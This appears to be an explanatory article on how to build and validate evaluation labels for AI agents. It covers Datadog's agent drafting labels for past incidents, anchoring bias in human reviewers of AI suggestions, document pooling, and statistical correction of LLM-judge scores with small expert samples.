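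*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) is a customer-support test built around this problem. Two invented companies change their policies over six stages, and after each change the researchers work out the right outcome of every existing ticket again. This is manageable because they recorded which rules determine each outcome, and a program checks the result. Agents that searched the original documents did 11 to 13 points worse on tickets whose rules had changed than on tickets with entirely new rules. The gap was 3 to 7 points for agents that relied on notes rewritten at each stage. The original documents included old policies alongside the new ones, while rewriting the notes replaced the old rules.

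Outdated text can mislead an agent even when no current rule contradicts it. In another test, Devanathan and colleagues deleted the clause that named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. The agents should have left the team blank or passed the ticket to a person. Six of the seven support agents, each built by a different AI model, failed every such ticket by sending it to a team named only in a retired note.

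Many old labels remain useful after a policy change, because any given change leaves most policies intact. At Airbnb, training on a mixture of old and new labels worked better than training on new ones alone. The share of relevant documents among the first eight results was 8% higher on older cases and 4% higher on recent ones. The gain on recent cases is more convincing, because a model can do well on older cases by reproducing answers that are no longer right. Both figures are averages, so they could hide worse results on the few policies that had changed. The pilot was too short to test how useful labels remain over several years of changes.

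Test labels need more care, because outdated ones can reverse a comparison. Revising the criteria can also change a score even when the system hasn't changed, as with criteria drift. LinkedIn therefore gives each written definition of a good search result a version number, as Le, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *SAGE*. It also keeps its expert-labelled set to a few hundred examples, which the experts can update within hours of a revision.

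Airbnb could do something similar with its much larger collection. Zhao and colleagues suggest splitting policies into small units, each with a version number and the dates when it applies. If every label were linked to such a unit, Airbnb could identify which labels a support worker needs to check again after a change to the refund policy.

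## Datadog: letting the agent draft labels for past incidents

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring online services, lets its AI agent draft labels, then uses them to test the agent. The agent, Bits Investigation, looks for the cause when something goes wrong in a company's systems. At Airbnb, support workers made every label themselves, although a model had written the replies they judged.

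Datadog needed a large set of labels because improving Bits in one area could make it worse in another. Barton describes a change that gave Bits the name of the affected service at the start of each investigation. It worked in a handful of test cases, but it also pulled in irrelevant signals that confused Bits in others. The engineers noticed only when Bits began to miss causes across the company. Testing each tool separately didn't catch such problems, since Bits could retrieve the right data and still identify the wrong component as the cause. Rerunning live investigations didn't work either, because the systems kept changing and the data expired.

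### From an alert to a cause

Each of Datadog's labels pairs the root cause of an incident with a "world snapshot" of the signals from that time, and the agent under test sees only the snapshot. The snapshot preserves the queries the agent would need, such as those for finding memory measurements, container logs and recent deployments, rather than a copy of all the raw data.

*How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team* (Shan and Ratchford) gives an example that starts with an alert about containers in CrashLoopBackOff. A container is a packaged program. In this state, it keeps crashing, and Kubernetes, the system that manages it, waits longer before each restart. The last column of the table lists ways an engineer could check each step.

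| Step | Finding | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A container keeps crashing | Number of restarts |
| Immediate cause | It used too much memory, so the system killed it | Entry in the system's log |
| Deeper cause | Abnormally large messages arrived through Kafka, which passes data between services | Message sizes before and during the crashes |
| Deepest causes | Inefficient code for reading the messages, and corrupt source maps (files that link compressed code to the original) | Memory use when the same code reads a similar message |

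An early version of Bits gave only the lack of memory as the cause. Shan and Ratchford call that answer "superficially correct", and it would be of limited use to an engineer, who might raise the memory limit and see the same crash the next day. A later version traced the crash further, to the large messages and the code that read them. It also considered a memory leak and too many simultaneous tasks, but didn't select either.

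The score therefore depends on how far the label traces the cause. Both versions of Bits pass if the label gives only a lack of memory, but the early version fails if the label gives the large messages as the cause. With more detailed labels, Datadog can also give credit for how close the agent came and whether it found useful evidence along the way.

### From hand-made labels to drafts

Datadog's engineers first labelled incidents by hand, using the company's own alerts. Shan and Ratchford write that hundreds of teams contributed. But Barton writes that the company was "burning engineering hours faster than creating labels", and the labelled incidents still covered too little of what customers encounter.

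Datadog then began building labels from users' feedback. When a customer comments on an investigation, the system combines the comment with the record of the investigation to reconstruct the root cause and the queries for the snapshot. This produced labels about ten times as fast. People still had to review each one, which took a lot of work when a comment was vague.

In the third stage, Bits drafted the labels, and a person checked and corrected them. Bits gathered related signals and could turn a comment such as "it was slow" into a statement about delays in a specific service. It then wrote out the whole causal chain, from the alert to the root cause. The time people spent validating each label fell by more than 95% in a single week.

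Barton doesn't give the actual times, but if validation had taken an hour, it would now take less than three minutes. At $100 an hour, the cost would fall from $100 to less than $5. Three minutes may be enough to confirm that the system killed a container, but probably not to rule out a memory leak.

Datadog later reduced human review further. Each draft receives confidence scores for qualities such as thoroughness, specificity and accuracy, and people review only the drafts that score below a threshold. This directs their time to doubtful cases, but it misses wrong drafts that score well. If 800 of 1,000 drafts clear the threshold and 5% of those are wrong, 40 wrong labels enter the test set unreviewed. Reviewing a random 100 of the 800 would find about five of them, enough to reveal the problem.

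Barton also reports that the quality of the root causes rose by roughly 30%. Quality here means that a cause would hold up in a "5 Whys" analysis, in which engineers keep asking why until they reach an underlying fault. Deeper root causes are an improvement, but a long causal chain can still be wrong, and reviewers may find it more convincing than a short one.

### Why the snapshots had to be messy

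The early snapshots contained only signals closely related to the root cause. Barton compares this to an open-book exam in which the student gets only the relevant pages. In the memory example, a snapshot with just the container's logs, its memory use and the message sizes would give the agent few other possible causes to consider.

Real systems contain many more suspicious signals. In one incident Shan and Ratchford describe, a service fell behind on its Kafka messages because of delays in recording which ones it had processed. An early version of Bits made 12 tool calls, one of which revealed the cause. But other calls returned critical errors from an upstream service, and Bits gave the wrong answer. It might well have passed a test that left those errors out.

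Datadog therefore widened the snapshots to include components that weren't involved in the failure but, for example, belonged to the same platform or team or had similar names. Rebuilding the labels this way cut the number of labels by 35% and the pass rate by about 11%.

The 11% fall could be in percentage points, which would take a pass rate of 70%, for example, to 59%, or it could be relative, which would take it to about 62%. The set of incidents changed as well, so the fall may not be due to noise alone. Comparing old and new snapshots of the same incidents would separate the two effects. Barton says the new tests predict how Bits performs in production, which is plausible, but gives no figures to support this.

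### The agent's part in its own answer key

Bits has information when it drafts a label that it lacks during a test, so the label can reveal a mistake in its original investigation. For example, if a customer writes that a database change caused the outage, Bits can work backwards from that cause, even if it originally identified a different one.

This protection is weaker when the customer approves the agent's conclusion. Customers have usually read that conclusion before they comment, and a tired engineer may accept "out of memory" because the service is running again. Bits then builds a causal chain around the answer and the reviewer sees a polished draft, so neither the customer nor the reviewer has to work out the cause from the signals alone. A model judge that Datadog has aligned with human judgments later compares the agent's answers with the label.

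A wrong cause can also distort the snapshot, since Datadog uses the causal chain to decide which related components to include. If Bits attributes the incident to large messages when the real cause was a faulty disk, the snapshot may contain nothing about the disk. A better agent tested on that snapshot would be marked down for rejecting the recorded cause and would have no evidence for the real one.

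Feedback also comes from only some users. Suppose Bits solves 800 of 1,000 incidents, and customers comment on half of its failures but only a tenth of its successes. That produces labels for 100 failures and 80 successes, so Bits would pass only 44% of a test on those incidents, even though it solves 80% overall. Datadog also deliberately looks for negative feedback and difficult cases. This helps find faults, but the resulting pass rate doesn't measure how often Bits succeeds for customers.

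Barton mentions several studies that compared the drafts with human judgments, but doesn't report how many people took part or how often they agreed. Without those figures, nobody outside Datadog can tell whether the faster process made the labels less accurate.

### What suggestions do to labels

Experiments on anchoring give some idea of the risk. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, workers chose from 20 labels, such as fear of catching the virus or mistrust of vaccines, for 200 excerpts about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

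One group worked without help. The other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text marked as AI-generated, or as highlighted answers already on the form.

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| Overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's measured accuracy (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
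| Excerpts labelled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

F1 falls when the model adds labels that aren't in the ground truth or misses labels that are. The last two rows compare the unaided group with the group that saw plain text suggestions.

People who saw the suggestions took longer, though part of the increase may be because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. The suggestions made people more confident. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how helpful they found them.

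GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so its score rose by 0.32 only because the ground truth had changed. The assisted labels were not necessarily worse, since the task was subjective, unaided crowdworkers often disagreed, and a suggestion can help readers notice something they missed. But because seeing the model's answers led people to choose labels that raised its score, that score can't be used to measure how well the model would match people who hadn't seen its answers.

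### Whether professionals resist

Schroeder and colleagues point out that specialists might behave differently. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), Choi, Akter and colleagues had four experts in international policy assign topics to interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without.

The experts worked at 225 words a minute with suggestions and 96 without. With suggestions, the share of GPT-4's topics that the experts also assigned rose from 44% to 71%, and the share of the experts' topics that GPT-4 had found rose from 58% to 80%. These shares correspond to an F1 of about 0.50 without suggestions and 0.75 with them, a shift similar to the crowdworkers'. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were only four experts and four interviews. In one interview, the share of GPT-4's topics that the experts also assigned rose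 only from 68% to 71%.

An earlier stage of the study showed that a model's suggestions can be incomplete. Two experts drew up a list of topics with GPT-4's help, and two others drew one up without it. The assisted pair mostly grouped or removed GPT-4's topics and ended with 12, while the other pair ended with 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which were missing from GPT-4's list. One of the five, civil society advocacy, appeared in about 16% of the material.

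*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which clinicians also marked fewer terms themselves when software had marked some first. The 18 participants, mostly senior medical students, marked clinical terms in patients' notes and matched them to a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. With the software's suggestions, the median participant found 58% of the remaining terms that needed more thought, compared with 74% for those who worked without these suggestions. They didn't notice the difference, and all of them said the suggestions made the remaining terms easier to mark.

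The median participant also accepted 17% of the wrong labels. Ten people accepted "persistence" for a patient with a persistent cough, though the vocabulary defines the term as mental perseverance. One participant accepted 8% of the wrong labels and another 58%, but these differences weren't clearly related to how well people did the task unaided. Datadog's most skilled engineers may therefore not be its most reliable reviewers. A reviewer who removes a false step from a causal chain could also fail to notice that another step is missing.

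Studies of medical images give mixed results on whether experience protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A Datadog reviewer who has just approved a run of good drafts is in a similar position to the radiologists after the first ten suggestions.

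*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, by contrast, reported that false AI findings had no visible effect on how often very experienced readers called a scan unremarkable. Inexperienced readers did so in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. The study had only nine readers across three levels of experience, so it doesn't show that experts are immune to automation bias.

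Suggestions can also improve average accuracy while causing particular mistakes. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. On average, they moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's.

Their average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. But in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants switched to the AI's side of 25%, a threshold for genetic testing. The switch moved 29 estimates to the correct side and 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates, to the wrong side. Participants gave the AI's estimate more weight under a ten-second time limit, which is a reason to worry about very fast review.

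AI training doesn't seem to remove the problem. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Doctors who could consult correct ChatGPT-4o recommendations scored 85% on six cases, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. No group worked without AI, so this gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

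These rates don't transfer directly to software incidents, but they are high enough to affect a test. Suppose Bits and a rival agent each find the right cause in 60 of 100 incidents. Bits also drafts the labels, and its draft always matches its own answer. If reviewers accept 17% of its 40 wrong drafts, as the median clinician did with wrong labels, about seven labels will be wrong in its favour and its score will rise to 67%. The rival, if it makes different mistakes, will lose credit for about four correct answers and score 56%, 11 points below Bits, even though the two agents are equally good.

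The same bias could penalise a new version of Bits for no longer making an old mistake. The effect is probably smaller at Datadog, because many drafts start from a cause that a customer supplied. Measuring it would require labels made without drafts.

### When drafts make labels better

Drafts can help a lot when a reviewer can check them against a record. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), four clinicians extracted facts such as smoking history and type of disease from patients' notes. A typical patient had more than 250 notes. For half their patients, the clinicians corrected a model's draft, which linked each answer to the passage it came from.

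Accuracy rose from 68% without drafts to 89% with them, and the median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6. Neuse and colleagues measured accuracy against labels that a clinician made separately with full access to the records, so the gain doesn't only come from people agreeing with the drafts. Accuracy improved most on facts that required reading several notes.

A smaller pilot in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* is consistent with this. With a model's draft, two medical researchers extracted data from clinical trial papers with an accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.80 without one, and took 27% less time.

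Some of Datadog's work resembles this. Reviewers can confirm from a log entry that the system killed a container, and see on a graph when messages became larger. It is harder to verify that the larger messages caused the crash, or that nothing else contributed. Linking each step of a draft to its evidence would make the log and graph checks faster. To check the cause, reviewers need to see the alternatives that Bits rejected and the evidence against them.

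### Safeguards and their evidence

Reviewers could record their own answer before they see the draft. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists who examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight gave provisional answers before seeing it.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its assessment from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. Answering first took no longer overall. But the radiologists who answered first changed their minds in only 5% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI, so they also lost some of its help. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 90% for those who answered first and 91% for the others.

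A clinic might reasonably prefer the slightly more accurate method, but independence matters more for a test set, because its purpose is to find the agent's mistakes. The radiologists who saw the AI first also agreed more with one another (a kappa of 0.55, compared with 0.49). If Datadog's reviewers agreed more after they started seeing drafts, that wouldn't necessarily mean the labels had improved.

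The model can still help after the person has answered. *WhoSaidIt (2026)*, a project that labels speakers' characteristics in several languages, shows annotators the model's output only after their first judgment. An expert then reviews the disagreements. In those cases, the annotators' original labels were usually correct but often incomplete. For example, the model's output included an inference they had missed, that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests the speaker is vegetarian. For a causal chain, an engineer could write down the main cause, then check the model's draft for missing contributors. This would take more time than correcting a draft, but less than writing the whole chain.

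Warnings about doubtful drafts have had mixed results. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, flags for high and low confidence had no noticeable effect, and participants said they paid little attention to them. A stronger warning worked better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors. The warning gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case, averaged from three other families of models. Half the recommendations were wrong, and doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't. The confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small. The trial can't show which part of the warning helped.

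Levy and colleagues propose planting errors among the suggested labels and telling people when they accept one. Datadog could plant 50 wrong causes among 1,000 drafts. If reviewers approved ten of them, it could estimate that reviewers miss 20% of such mistakes. It could then remove the planted errors before using the labels. The estimate would be too low if the planted errors were easier to spot than the agent's own. Levy and colleagues didn't test whether immediate feedback makes people more careful.

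Using a different model to draft the labels should reduce the advantage Bits gets from its own mistakes, but models can share errors. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than with unaided people. Llama's F1 was 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against the crowd's. Labels drafted by one model could therefore still favour the other.

None of these methods shows how much bias remains, so Datadog would also need a subset of labels from people who have not seen the draft or the agent's conclusion. The unaided group in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment served this purpose, and without it the rise in GPT-4's score would have looked like good performance.

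Suppose engineers label 100 randomly chosen incidents without seeing the drafts, while others check the drafts for the same incidents. If Bits scores 70% against the blind labels and 80% against the checked drafts, the drafts may be inflating its score, or the blind labellers may have missed some causes. Where the labels differ, a senior engineer could decide between them without knowing which came from a draft. The blind labels would cost $10,000 at an hour per incident and $100 an hour, not counting the senior engineer's time. The sample could also help correct the score on the remaining incidents statistically.

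The blind labellers would have to work from the original data rather than the snapshot, because a snapshot built around a wrong cause may not contain the evidence for the right one. They would need to start before that data expires, so Datadog would have to choose the sample as incidents happen.

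## Getting more from few labels: document pooling and statistical correction

A company like Datadog could afford to label 100 incidents without drafts, but testing a search system thoroughly can take tens of thousands of expert judgments. Microsoft's *Efficient Ground Truth Generation for Search Evaluation* (2025) describes a system that searches 1,839 single-page technical documents for technicians on a production floor. To find every correct result for 50 queries, experts would have had to check each page against each query, making 50 × 1,839 = 91,950 judgments. At an assumed one minute each, that would take more than 1,500 hours, and the experts had little time to spare from their work on the floor.

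### Judging only the likely pages

Microsoft used pooling, a method from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which evaluates search systems. Several search methods each return their highest-ranked documents for a query. The developers merge the lists and remove duplicates. Experts judge only the documents in this pool, and all others count as irrelevant.

For each query, the project pooled the top 100 pages from a text search, which matches words, a vector search, which matches meaning, and a hybrid search. Each pool held between 100 and 300 pages, depending on how much the results overlapped. Microsoft mentions 10,500 documents at this stage, which would average 210 per query for 50 queries.

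That was still too many, so GPT-4o scored each page in the pool from 0 to 5 for relevance. It used an image of the page because the answer to a technician's question may be in a diagram. To choose a cut-off, experts marked the relevant pages in a calibration subset, about 30% of the total. A cut-off of 4 kept about 90% of the pages they had marked as relevant. Experts then reviewed only the pages that scored 4 or 5, in a tool that displayed each page so they didn't have to find it in a file.

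The published result is for 23 queries rather than 50. Checking every page would have taken 23 × 1,839 = 42,297 judgments, but the experts had to review only 246, or about 11 per query. They probably made more judgments than that in total, because the 246 don't seem to include the calibration. If they calibrated on seven of the 23 queries, with 210 pages each, that added 1,470 judgments, which would still bring the total to only about 4% of the 42,297.

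### What the pool leaves out

The cut-off loses about one relevant page in ten, and pooling loses an unknown number more. Microsoft assumes that a page outside the top 100 of all three searches is unlikely to be relevant. This assumption would be safer if the searches were more varied, but a hybrid search usually combines the other two, so it will tend to miss the same pages. If the calibration pages also came from the pool, the 90% figure doesn't account for the relevant pages lost in pooling.

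Relevant pages missing from the labels matter most when a team tests a new search method. Suppose a query has 20 relevant pages, and the experts labelled 16 of them. The current search finds 15 of the 16 labelled pages and none of the four unlabelled ones. A new search finds 14 of the labelled pages and all four unlabelled ones. The new search has found 18 relevant pages and the current one 15, but when measured against the labels, the new search scores 14/16, or 88%, and the current one scores 15/16, or 94%.

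A small random sample of the discarded pages wouldn't show whether many relevant ones had been missed, because relevant pages are so rare. If experts checked 300 of the roughly 42,000 discarded pairs of query and page and found nothing relevant, as many as 1% of the pairs, or about 420, could still be relevant. That is more than the experts originally reviewed. It makes more sense to check pages just below the cut-off, and to add a new method's top results to the pool before comparing that method with the old ones.

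Microsoft accepts the losses in return for the smaller workload. This is reasonable for comparing the three searches that supplied the pool, but riskier for checking whether technicians will find every relevant safety warning.

### Correcting a model judge with a random sample

Pooling saves work because most pages are irrelevant to most queries. It doesn't help when every agent run needs a verdict, but a model judge can then grade all the runs while experts grade a random sample to measure the judge's error. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses the average error on that sample to correct the judge's overall result.

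Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out the calculation for passes and failures, with a pass counting as 1 and a failure as 0:

corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on the judge-only runs − average of (judge's verdict − expert's verdict) on the labelled runs

Suppose an agent's true pass rate is 70%. A judge grades 2,000 runs, and both the judge and experts grade another 100. The judge is right on 90% of both good and bad runs. It therefore passes 63% of runs correctly (0.70 × 0.90) and 3% wrongly (0.30 × 0.10), for a total of 66%. In a typical sample of 100, the experts pass 70 runs and the judge passes 66, so the judge's average error is −0.04. Subtracting that from its 0.66 pass rate on the 2,000 runs gives 0.70.

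The correction is right on average however bad the judge is, but any one sample of 100 may be unusual. The variance measures how much the result would change from one sample to another:

variance = p(1 − p)/n + [(1 − θ)(1 − q0) + θ(1 − q1) − (θ − p)²]/m

Here θ is the true pass rate and p is the share of runs the judge passes. The judge alone scores n runs, and m runs are labelled. The judge passes a good run with probability q1 and fails a bad one with probability q0.

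More judge-only runs shrink the part divided by n, and they are cheap. The part divided by m is the uncertainty in the correction, which depends mainly on how often the judge is wrong, and only more expert labels can reduce it. In the example:

variance = 0.66 × 0.34/2,000 + (0.03 + 0.07 − 0.0016)/100 = 0.00011 + 0.00098 = 0.00110

Without the judge, the variance of the experts' pass rate would be 0.70 × 0.30/100 = 0.0021, nearly twice the corrected variance. The experts alone would need about 190 labels to match the corrected result. Using the judge reduces the margin of error from about 9 percentage points to 6.5.

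With a slightly worse judge, right 80% of the time, the same calculation makes the 100 labels worth about 102, so the 2,000 extra verdicts add almost nothing.

### How much weight to give the judge

The problem with a mediocre judge is that the correction brings in more noise than the judge's verdicts remove. A tuned version of the method therefore gives the judge a weight, w:

estimate = experts' pass rate + w × (judge's pass rate on the judge-only runs − judge's pass rate on the labelled runs)

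This form also shows how a judge helps. If the 100 labelled runs happen to be unusually easy, the judge will probably pass more of them than of the other 2,000, which lowers the estimate. The formula is the same as the original correction when the weight is 1, and leaves out the judge's verdicts when it is 0.

The table shows what 100 expert labels are worth in the example, calculated from the formulas that Chen and colleagues give.

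| Judge is right | Judge's own pass rate | Worth with a weight of 1 | Best weight | Worth with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 66% | 192 labels | 0.71 | 233 labels |
| 80% of the time | 62% | 102 labels | 0.51 | 144 labels |
| 70% of the time | 58% | 71 labels | 0.33 | 115 labels |

Tuning the judge's weight helps most when full weight would make the estimate less precise than the experts' labels alone. This happens with a judge that is right 70% of the time, though even this judge improves the estimate slightly at the best weight. The best weight depends on the true pass rate and the judge's accuracy, so the developer has to estimate it from the labels.

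Chen and colleagues tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They took 414 to 494 votes for each of three pairs of models and treated only a random 10% as known. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges. Without correction, GPT-4o-mini's 90% confidence interval for one pair never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits, and neither judge's interval did for another pair. With the tuned correction, the intervals contained it about 90% of the time, as they should.

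But the corrected intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 known votes alone would have given intervals of about 23 to 26 points, without any judge. So the correction accounted for the judges' errors but didn't reduce the number of votes needed. The judges were weak on this task, and with so few votes, uncertainty about the weight may have cancelled out the little information they added.

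Small samples can also make the result look more certain than it is. In simulations by Gao, Sicilia and Shi (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026), the standard significance test for the corrected estimate produced too many false positives when there were few labels. They propose a permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the observed differences at random to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce. This test needs more data to detect a real difference, but it was more reliable in these simulations.

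### Conditions on the sample

The correction works only if the labelled runs are a random sample of the runs being graded. Labels that come from customers' comments, as many of Datadog's do, contain too many failures and would give the wrong average error.

The experts also have to judge without seeing the model judge's verdict. In the example, the judge makes ten mistakes in 100 runs. If anchoring led the experts to accept half of those mistakes, the measured error would be −0.02 instead of −0.04, and the corrected pass rate would be 68%.

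Each new version of the agent also needs new labels. A judge that scores one version fairly may score the next too low, perhaps because the new answers are shorter. Prediction-powered inference therefore reduces the number of cases experts must label for each version, but does not remove the need to label some each time. A team that tests a new version every week may still get better value from paying an expert to write reference answers.

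### Why a judge can at most double the labels

With the best weight and unlimited judge verdicts, the value of the labels depends on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts':

most that one label can be worth = 1 / (1 − correlation²)

The squared correlation is about 0.60 for the 90% judge in the example, so 100 labels could never be worth more than about 250, even with a million judge-only runs.

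Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that the squared correlation between the judge's and the experts' verdicts is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the experts on at least half of the runs, but no more often than the tested model passes. No correction method can then make one expert label worth more than two labels used without the judge. The proof assumes that every verdict is a pass or a failure, the labelled runs are a random sample, the estimate is right on average, and the method doesn't model which kinds of case the judge gets wrong. A slightly weaker version holds for judges that give continuous scores.

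The limit applies when the agent is good, because failures are then rare but the judge still makes mistakes as often. If the agent passes 90 of 100 runs and the judge is still right 90% of the time, the judge catches nine of the ten failures but also fails nine of the 90 good runs, so half of the failures it reports are false. With 2,000 judge-only runs, 100 labels are then worth about 159 at the best weight and 89 at full weight. When the agent passed 70%, they were worth 233 at the best weight.

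Companies most want a cheap judge for their newest model, but that model may well be as good as the best judge they have. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 later won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons. If each comparison were scored as a pass or a fail and the grader had not improved, using it could at most halve the number of expert comparisons needed.

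The condition compares two different abilities, so it doesn't always hold, even for the best models. A judge given an expert's reference answer may have a much easier task than the agent, and may agree with experts far more often than the agent passes. The saving can then be greater, though the reference answer itself costs money.

In tests on multiple-choice questions and on conversations, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings of more than half, and only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. The theory also covers cheap human raters who stand in for experts, such as InstructAI's developers, because it doesn't depend on the judge being a model.

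### High agreement is not enough

Dorner and colleagues show that skipping the correction is risky even when a judge has high agreement with experts. A judge that agrees with experts on 85% of runs can still put an agent's pass rate 15 points too high or too low if all its mistakes go the same way. Its mistakes might raise one agent's rate and lower another's, so it can reliably rank only agents that differ by more than 30 points. Reliably ranking two agents 2 points apart would require more than 99% agreement on both.

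This is the worst case, and most judges' mistakes partly cancel out. But one bad pattern is quite plausible at the frontier. Imagine a test of 100 yes-or-no questions where the answer key comes from a judge that gets 84 right. Model A gets the same 84 right, plus five more. Model B gets those 84 right, plus ten more. Each model matches the key wherever it is right along with the judge or wrong along with it:

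| | Truly correct | Matches the judge's key |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 89 | 84 + 11 = 95 |
| Model B | 94 | 84 + 6 = 90 |

Model B loses points whenever it doesn't repeat one of the judge's mistakes. Dorner and colleagues show the same reversal with GPT-4's answers as the key and hypothetical improvements to Claude Sonnet. When they used Llama 3 70B's answers to grade ten real models, the ranking changed a lot but wasn't fully reversed.

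### Sending experts the doubtful cases

A random sample uses many expert labels on runs that the judge was almost certain to get right. Active sampling makes experts more likely to label runs where the judge's verdict is in doubt. This method falls outside the assumptions of Dorner and colleagues' proof, so it can in principle beat the factor of two.

Another judge might be right on 90% of 2,000 runs. It has low confidence on 400 of them and is wrong on 40% of those, but it is wrong on only 2.5% of the other 1,600. The best plan is to select runs for labelling with probability proportional to the square root of the judge's error rate on similar runs. The square root of 0.4 is four times that of 0.025, so each low-confidence run should be four times as likely to get a label. With 100 labels, 50 would go to the 400 low-confidence runs and 50 to the 1,600 others.

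Averaging the judge's errors over these 100 runs would give an error rate of 21%, because half of them are doubtful. To correct for this, the calculation counts each labelled run in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. An error on a doubtful run, which had a 1 in 8 chance, counts eight times, and an error on any other run counts 32 times. At full weight, the 100 labels are about as informative as 156 random ones used with the same judge.

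The method depends on the judge being unsure when it is likely to be wrong. If a judge confidently accepts "out of memory" as a root cause, few of those runs will reach an expert, and each one that does will have a large effect on the result. Every run therefore needs a reasonable chance of selection, however confident the judge is.

In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) use labelled cases to learn where a judge tends to be wrong, based on simple features such as document length rather than the judge's own confidence. Their method also decides whether to send each case to a cheap judge, an expensive one or both.

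Across 47 combinations of dataset, judge prices and budget, the method gave confidence intervals about 20% narrower on average than spending the whole budget on random labels. Matching that precision with random labels alone would take about 56% more labels. A version restricted to the expensive judge narrowed the intervals by about 15%. Plain prediction-powered inference with the cheap judge made them 5% wider, so a developer who skipped the tuning would have done better without that judge.

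These savings don't count the labels needed to start the method. If it needs 200 labels at the start and then saves 36 in each later round of 100, the total saved will exceed those 200 in the sixth of those rounds, provided the way the judge scores hasn't changed by then. Brawand and colleagues found that recalibrating on a small fresh sample after a change didn't consistently help. None of their four datasets relied on expert verdicts. The one closest to expert work used summaries of hospital lab results, and the researchers created the inconsistencies by altering the records.

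### Choosing a sample that looks typical

The Metric Match method of Unell and colleagues instead estimates how closely a judge's scores follow the experts' scores, which a developer may want to know before using the judge.

Several other models first score every case. The method then draws 20 random subsets of the size the developer can afford to have labelled, and picks the one where the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them across all cases. Experts label only this subset. The idea is that if a sample shows unusually high or low agreement between the judge and other models, the judge's agreement with people on that sample is probably unusual too.

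Across 15 sets of human ratings and five judges, the method reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% compared with random selection. In a medical example, it needed 25 labels to do as well as 50 random ones, saving $1,041.67 at an oncologist's rate, assuming five minutes per label.

A developer who runs the method once can't count on that gain, because it came closer to the truth than a random sample in only 53.8% of trials. Since the average error still fell considerably, the benefit probably comes from avoiding a few very unrepresentative samples. The advantage was largest with five or ten labels and mostly gone by 50.

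The method also loses the guarantee of being right on average. If the judge and the other models make the same mistakes on some cases, they will agree, and the selection will not flag those cases for an expert.

### Several judges at different prices

Developers can often choose between a cheap judge and one that costs several times as much. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how to divide a budget between such judges and experts. The cheap judge can grade everything, the better judge can grade part of it to correct the cheap one, and experts can grade a smaller part to correct the better judge. The method uses a set of fully labelled cases to work out how many verdicts to buy from each.

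With 250 such cases, it gave more precise results than any fixed choice of judges on three tasks, though the labels for one task came from a stronger model rather than from people. On small budgets it relied mostly on the cheapest judge, and it added more expensive ones as the budget grew. The higher price was not always worth paying, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts correlated no more closely with people's votes between two chatbots than those of the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

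In another task, spotting errors in mathematical proofs, Cowen-Breen and colleagues stopped a judge's reasoning after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words. The judge became more accurate with more reasoning, but its bias didn't generally shrink, so longer reasoning wouldn't have replaced the correction.

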